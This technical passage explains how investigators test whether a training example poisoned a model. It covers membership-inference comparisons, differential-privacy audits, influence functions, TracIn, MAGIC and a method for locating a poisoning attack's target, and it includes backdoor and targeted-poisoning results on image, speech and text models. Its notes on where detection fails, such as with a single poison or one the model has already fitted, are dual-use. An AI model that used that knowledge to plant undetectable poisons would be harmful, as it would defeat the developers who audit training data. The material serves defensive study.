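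"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" trained 256 comparison models to test whether an image had been in a model's training data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test identified 8.4% of the training examples of a CIFAR-10 model and 27.6% of those of a CIFAR-100 model. A simpler test, which used one loss threshold for all images, was right 59.4% of the time on a set of CIFAR-10 images of which half were training examples. At the 0.1% rate it identified essentially none, because some images have a low loss even in models that never trained on them. A test for poisoning likewise needs to compare the model's output on the target input with the outputs of unpoisoned models on that same input, rather than with an average over all inputs.

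Two findings also apply to poisoning tests. With fewer than 64 models, estimating a single standard deviation for all examples worked better than estimating a separate one for each. The test worked best when the comparison models used the same training recipe as the model under investigation. A wrong guess about random crops and flips hurt the test most.

The method is still current. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), it is widely regarded as the best test at very low false-alarm rates when only the model's outputs are available. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) uses the same normal approximation for each example.

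Carlini and colleagues also compared different kinds of inserted image. They added 1,000 images at a time to CIFAR-10 and measured

|average with the image − average without it| / (sum of the two standard deviations)

For ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this value clustered near zero. Correctly labelled images from another source scored somewhat higher, and CIFAR-10 test images with random labels scored much higher. A mislabelled image is therefore a demanding control, because its presence is easy to detect even without crafting. But the scores measure only how models respond to the inserted image, not how it changes their response to another target. The standard deviations also include variation from training each model on a different half of the data. If the rest of the dataset were fixed, the spread would probably be smaller and the groups easier to separate.

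An investigator could apply the same ratio to the target's margin. Suppose the margin has a standard deviation of 2 and averages 4 without the poison and 3 with it. An experiment with 63 runs per group would usually detect this shift of half a standard deviation. Suppose also that the model under investigation gives the target a margin of −1, so the target has changed class. At −1, the curve for poisoned models is about three times as high as the curve for clean ones, so even this flip only about triples the odds that the model was poisoned. An investigator can therefore establish that a poison has an effect on average and still not know whether it caused the flip in one particular model.

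### Privacy audits that insert one example

A privacy audit checks a training procedure claimed to provide differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome. The auditor trains many models with a chosen example and many without it, then tries to tell the two groups apart. If some result occurs with probability p₁ when the example is present and p₀ when it is absent, the privacy parameter ε must be at least ln(p₁/p₀), ignoring δ. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lowest plausible value of p₁ and the highest plausible value of p₀.

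Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used poisoned examples in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, placing them along the direction in which the data vary least and giving them the label with the lowest predicted probability. They used 500 models from each group to choose a threshold on the model's output for the poison, then tested that threshold on 500 new models from each group. With 500 test models per group, even perfect separation can prove only that ε is at least 4.54, at 99% confidence.

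The table shows results for small networks trained to distinguish T-shirts from trousers. Training clipped each example's gradient to a maximum length but added no noise, so it provided no privacy guarantee.

| Randomness of the starting weights | Maximum length 0.5 | Maximum length 1 | Maximum length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Half the usual amount | 0.29 | 0.95 | 2.36 |
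| Usual amount | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Twice the usual amount | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

When all networks started from the same weights, the auditors could tell every poisoned network from every clean one. With the usual random starting weights, the same kind of poison was much harder to detect. Jagielski and colleagues tested one, two, four and eight copies of the poison, divided each bound by the number of copies, and reported the best result. A result of 4.54 is therefore possible only with a single copy, but the lower figures may come from several.

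The starting weights probably matter so much because the data barely change them along the poison's direction. On shopping records, where a penalty on large weights and longer training reduced the role of the starting weights, the bound reached 4.52 even with the usual randomness. An investigator who controls the seeds can pair runs by their starting weights to remove much of the noise those weights cause, but an audit has to keep that noise to measure what someone without the seeds could learn.

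In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) made a comparison close to that between a poisoned example and a random benign one. Using differentially private training, they inserted either a random example or one crafted to have a high loss on a set of comparison models. With ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, their test detected the random example in 1.7% of the models trained on it, 8.5 times the false alarm rate of 0.2% in the other models. But 0.2% is only two false alarms in 1,000 trials, and the guaranteed lower bound on ε was just 0.31, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4. The crafted example gave a higher bound than the random one on all three datasets, though still well below the theoretical limit.

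In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues trained 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks with one extra image and 1,000 without it. Blank and mislabelled images were the easiest to detect. With clipping but no noise, the lower bounds on ε ranged from 23.4 to 41.0, depending on the clipping length, and the highest possible result was 44.0. With 1,000 trials, the 2021 audit could not have produced a bound above 5.60. Nasr and colleagues could exceed that limit because they assumed a particular shape for the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, which let them extrapolate to events too rare to observe. If δ was 0.00001, as elsewhere in the paper, the bounds correspond to two groups about four to six standard deviations apart. At that distance, one can nearly always tell from a single model whether the image was in its training data.

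Adding enough noise to guarantee ε = 8 changed this result. The audit's best lower bound was then about 1.6, and the audit found no measurable effect on a dataset of random pixels and labels.

These audits measure how the model responds to the inserted example, so they can't show whether that example changed the prediction for a different target. An audit could test for poisoning by measuring the target's margin instead of the inserted example's loss, but the groups' results would usually differ much less, so the test would need more runs.

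Recent audits need far fewer runs, but they don't measure what one particular poison did to one target, which still takes repeated training with and without that poison. Nasr and colleagues also describe a two-run audit that comes close to the theoretical limit. It checks for the inserted example's gradient in every update, so each training step provides a measurement, and the auditor needs access to all the updates. It is good at finding faulty privacy code, such as a program that clips gradients after averaging them instead of before. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) lists a method by Steinke and colleagues that needs only one run. It randomly includes or leaves out many examples and counts how often an auditor correctly guesses which ones the model trained on, which gives a bound for the training procedure as a whole.

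## Estimating the influence of one example without retraining

Testing one suspected example by repeated training can take hundreds of runs, and someone has to choose the example first. A program can instead use calculus to estimate, from one finished run, how much each training example contributed to the prediction for a target, and then rank them all. These estimates work best when an example's effect is small, so they are less reliable for an example designed to have a large effect.

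### One step of training

Suppose training takes one step on a single example, with learning rate η. Let g be the gradient of that example's loss and g_t the gradient of the target's loss, both at the current weights. The step moves the weights by −ηg. For a small move, the target's loss changes by about the dot product of the move and g_t:

change in the target's loss ≈ −η (g_t · g)

Training on the example lowers the target's loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions. A poisoner wants to raise the loss when it is computed with the target's true label.

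Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these effects over every step that used the example. With batches of size b, their score, called TracIn, is

TracIn = sum over those steps of (η/b) × (g_t · g)

A positive score means that the example lowered the target's loss. In a check of the approximation on 100 random test images, using a small network trained on MNIST digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978.

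Saving the weights at every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints, as if training had visited every example at each checkpoint. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, this can make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

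They also used TracIn to look for labelling errors. They mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for two rival methods. This is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment didn't test whether the scores predict an example's effect on a different input.

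TracIn also ignores how later training steps change an example's effect. Suppose a model has one weight, and each later step on other data undoes 10% of any remaining shift in that weight. After 50 such steps, only about 0.5% of the shift caused by the poison remains, but TracIn still counts all of it. The score describes how the loss fell during training, so it doesn't estimate what would have happened without the poison.

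### How the optimum moves

Influence functions address that question directly, at least for a model trained to its optimum. Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ be the weights that minimise it. Now add an example's loss L with a small weight ε. The optimum moves by some amount Δ, and at the new optimum the total gradient is zero:

∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(θ + Δ) = 0

The gradient of R was zero at the old optimum, so for a small move it is now about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second term is about εg. Solving for Δ gives

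Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Adding one full example to the n existing ones corresponds to ε = 1/n, so

change in the target's loss ≈ −(1/n) g_t · H⁻¹g

This resembles the one-step formula, with H⁻¹/n in place of the learning rate. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other examples limit the change in the weights. The same gradient moves the weights much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply. The attack that changed one dog or fish photograph and flipped 57% of its targets used the inverse-Hessian formula to choose the pixel changes.

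A network with a million weights has a Hessian, H, with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹g_t for one target by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H, without storing the matrix. Estimating each training example's influence on that target then takes only the example's gradient and one dot product. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 digit images, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining without each of the 500 most influential images.

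### An extreme example in one dimension

A model with a single weight w shows where the approximation fails. It predicts wx for an input x, and its loss is ½(wx − y)². There are 100 clean examples, all with the input 1 and the label 0, so the clean weight is 0. Adding an example with input x and label y changes the weight to exactly

w = xy/(100 + x²)

The influence function, calculated from the clean model, gives xy/100 instead. It leaves out the x² because it uses the curvature of the clean loss, which doesn't include the curvature the new example adds.

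An investigator usually has the poisoned model rather than the clean one, and wants to estimate the effect of removing the suspected example. The error then goes the other way:

| Input and label of the added example | True change in the weight | Estimate for adding it | Estimate for removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 |
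| −500 and −2,501 | 5 | 12,505 | 0.002 |

The last row shows the poison constructed earlier by Hoang's method. The estimate is about 2,500 times too large for adding it and about 2,500 times too small for removing it. After training on the poison, the model fits it closely, so little of its gradient remains, and nearly all the curvature in H comes from the poison.

The estimates rank the examples' effects much more accurately than they measure their size. At the optimum, the poison's gradient balances the combined gradients of the 100 clean examples, so its removal score is still 100 times as large as any of theirs. In linear regression, recalculating H without the suspected example makes the removal estimate exact. A neural network has no such simple correction, because its loss isn't quadratic.

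The shape of the loss can cause the same kind of error. Koh and Liang found that influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of examples on a classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score), which is also the loss in Peinemann and colleagues' proof. This loss is straight on both sides of a corner, so its second derivative does not reflect that an example's gradient falls to zero once its score reaches 1. If a poisoned example has length 10 in a direction that the clean data never use, and C = 1, the influence function predicts a weight of 10 along that direction, but the true weight is 0.1. For ordinary digit images, replacing the corner with a smooth curve when calculating influence raised the correlation between predicted effects and those measured by retraining to 0.95.

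### The dispute over deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, an assumption deep networks rarely meet. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights that hadn't converged. They made the Hessian invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was still 0.86.

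Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success didn't carry over reliably to other networks. They began with networks small enough that they could calculate the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. They compared the estimated ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. On larger networks, the results also depended heavily on the chosen test input.

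Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, returned to these experiments and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates. A more far-reaching reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They argue that in deep networks, the usual calculation doesn't approximate retraining at all, but gives the influence for a different training problem. That problem starts from the finished weights θ_s and minimises

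average change in outputs + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖² + ε × (loss on the chosen example)

The first term measures how far the network's outputs on the training data have moved from their current values, using a distance derived from the loss (a Bregman divergence). The second term limits how far the weights can move. When ε is zero, the finished network is already a minimum of this objective, even if training stopped early. Repeating the derivation then gives

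Δ ≈ −ε(G + λI)⁻¹g

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the network itself, and λ is the damping. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the result and stresses that this is the exact influence for the modified problem. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use the same approach for language models.

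For a suspected poison, this estimate describes what would happen if someone adjusted the trained network to fit the poison slightly less while keeping its other outputs nearly the same. A network trained from scratch without the poison could turn out quite different. This explains why estimates differ from retraining results, but it doesn't tell us what retraining would produce.

### Differentiating through the whole run

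Another approach makes no assumption about an optimum and follows the training run itself. Let r be the derivative of the weights with respect to the weight given to one example's loss. It starts at zero, and each step of gradient descent updates it:

new r = (I − ηH)r − (η/b)g

Here H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The last term is the example's direct effect on the current update, and it appears only when the batch contains the example. The first term, which TracIn leaves out, carries forward the example's effects from earlier updates.

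For a single weight with constant curvature h, each step multiplies the earlier effect by 1 − ηh. If every batch is the full dataset of n examples and g stays constant, the pushes form a geometric series that sums to −g/(nh). This is the influence-function formula, so the two methods agree with enough training. But when the curvature is negative, the effect grows. With ηh = −0.01, an early push becomes about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

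Ilyas and Engstrom, in *MAGIC*, compute this derivative exactly for real networks. They fix the network's starting weights, the batch order and every other random choice, then work backwards from the target's loss through the whole training run. This gives the derivative with respect to the weight of every training example at once. The calculation takes longer than an ordinary training run because it has to reload or recompute the network's earlier states. For one CIFAR-10 test image, it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, about three to five times as long as training the network.

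To test the method, they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the loss on a test image with the method's prediction. Over many random subsets, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses, averaged over 50 test images, was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97. Removing more of the data, up to 20%, made the predictions less accurate.

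MAGIC requires smooth training, in which small changes to the examples' weights cause only small changes in the derivative. This requirement may explain why the numbers above seem to conflict with Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit can make two networks disagree as much as different seeds do. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis from there, but this misses any effect a poison had during those steps.

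MAGIC suits an investigation in which the target is known and the developer has kept enough records to repeat the run. The scores of the benign examples provide a comparison group without extra computation. However, Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing 500 random images at a time, none of them crafted. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example assumes that the output changes linearly with the example's weight. In the regression above, the prediction would be the same 0.002 for a poison whose true effect is 5.

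### One model or the average of many

MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have changed. Most other methods aim at the average over new training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom show why no estimate of the average can fully predict a single run. If f is the target's loss after training on some dataset with a random seed, and f̂ is the prediction, then

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

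A better method can reduce the first term, but the second is training variance, which no choice of f̂ can remove. Fixing the seed makes the variance zero. Accurate predictions for many individual seeds give an accurate average, but an accurate average doesn't determine the result for any one seed.

So a developer asking whether a poison flipped the target in the deployed model needs the prediction for that model, not the average.

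Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the spread over runs as well as the average. They train several networks on the full dataset, calculate r for each, and use it to shift each network's output to where it would be without the example. The original and shifted outputs then give two estimated distributions, without any retraining. Three ways to compare them are the difference in means, the difference in variances and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions, this distance is

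√[(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²]

Suppose the target's margin averages 4 across clean runs with a standard deviation of 2, so about 2% of those runs misclassify it. One poisoned example lowers the average to 2 without changing the standard deviation. Another doubles the standard deviation to 4 without changing the average. Both raise the misclassification rate to about 16% and produce distributions at a Wasserstein distance of 2 from the clean one, but comparing means would detect only the first.

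In a toy regression by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the training point that mainly affected the spread had the largest Wasserstein influence, ahead of the point that shifted the mean most. They also searched the MNIST digits for examples whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

### Why the formula can work without convexity

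The same work explains why influence functions can be useful even when the loss has many local minima. Under certain conditions, if a run settles into a local minimum, its derivative r converges to the influence function calculated at that minimum, plus a part along directions in which the loss is flat. Shifting each trained network by the estimate from its own minimum therefore gives an approximate sample of networks trained without the example. On a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little.

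The conditions include a learning rate that shrinks suitably and an example whose gradient has no component along the flat directions. A poisoned example in a direction absent from the clean data can violate the second condition. Without weight decay, the clean loss is flat in that direction, so the ordinary inverse doesn't exist. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, ignores flat directions, so it would estimate the effect of adding the poison as zero.

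An influence function also describes movement within only one valley of the loss, so it misses any change in which valley training reaches. This doesn't matter if the example only changes which seed leads to which valley, because the distribution of models stays the same. But if a poisoned example makes training more likely to end in a particular valley, the influence function misses that part of its effect.

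Mlodozeniec and colleagues also answer the critics, arguing that low agreement with leave-one-out retraining can reflect noisy training rather than a bad estimate, since removing one example barely changes the distribution. This is a good explanation for large networks trained with random batches, but it is less convincing for Basu and colleagues' Iris experiments, which had few sources of noise because they used the full dataset at every step and retrained from the already trained weights. The lack of weight decay seems a likelier cause there, because the Hessian was singular and the optimum wasn't unique.

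### Where errors build up during a run

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of methods that estimate an example's influence by following the training run. To find the true effect, they left an example out of a single training step, repeated the rest of the run, and recorded the change in loss on a validation example.

One large source of error was a mismatch between the formula and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most formulas assume stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale the step for each weight. An example therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the weights. Deng and colleagues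 derived a formula that includes both effects. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested for each model:

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
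| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but the largest relative gain, 500%, only raised a correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still nearly useless for ranking examples.

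Most of the remaining error came from treating the change in the weights as linear. Each step adds some error, and larger steps add more, so the estimates were worst at high learning rates and for examples removed early in the run. For examples removed near the end, the AdamW formula ranked those within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate. The poor early estimates are a problem for studying poisoning, because Kwok and colleagues found that a small change has the greatest effect on where a network ends up if it occurs in the earliest part of training. A poisoned example is also used on every pass through the data, whereas Deng and colleagues removed each example from only one step.

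### Finding an unknown target

Influence scores can also help when nobody knows which test input an attack targets. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, look for test inputs whose predictions depend unusually strongly on a small group of training examples.

They first found that standard influence scores could miss even an obvious group of influential examples. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These networks classified every test zero as an airplane, while networks trained without the zeros were close to guessing. Yet none of the four standard methods they tried, including TracIn and influence functions, consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples for a test zero. The zeros are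 so alike that a network learns them quickly, after which their losses and gradients are tiny. In the regression example, the removal estimate similarly became too small once the model fitted the poison.

Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn's checkpoints, this gives

score = sum over checkpoints of (η/b) × (g_t · g)/(‖g_t‖ ‖g‖)

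The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Using it greatly improved the ranking of the zeros, but the score no longer estimates how much the loss would change. It can help an investigator choose which examples to test, but it can't measure their effects. A lone poisoned example may need the correction less than the zeros did, because there are no similar examples to help the network learn it quickly.

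The search for a target then works as follows:

1. For each test input under suspicion, calculate the scores of all the training examples.
2. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme scores can't distort.
3. Take the κ-th largest result, where κ is a small number such as 2 or 10, and rank the test inputs by it.
4. For the top-ranked input, remove the training examples with the most extreme scores and retrain, repeating until the prediction changes.

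Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on four published attacks:

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Clean or total training examples | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits | 30 per digit, some held out for validation | 3,000 clean | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in images | 150 | 10,000 total | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Targeted poisoning of text | 50 | 67,349 clean | 99.6% | 0.02% |
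| Targeted poisoning of images | 50 | 25,000 total | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The method identified targets almost perfectly for the first three attacks. For the fourth, the true target usually ranked first. Removing the suspicious examples stopped the attack on every target analysed, but the procedure guarantees this because it keeps removing examples until the prediction changes. The small number of clean examples removed is better evidence that the scores identified the poisoned ones.

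None of these tests used just one poisoned example. The fewest used in additional experiments was six, in the speech data. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the method may fail when there are fewer poisoned examples than κ, which could happen if a target is easy to influence.

With κ set to 1, the search could flag a single poison, but also any benign example with an unusually high score. Feldman and Zhang found ImageNet test images that depended strongly on ordinary training images, and most of them depended on exactly one. A near-duplicate photograph could therefore produce the same pattern as a lone poison, with one very high score among thousands of low ones.
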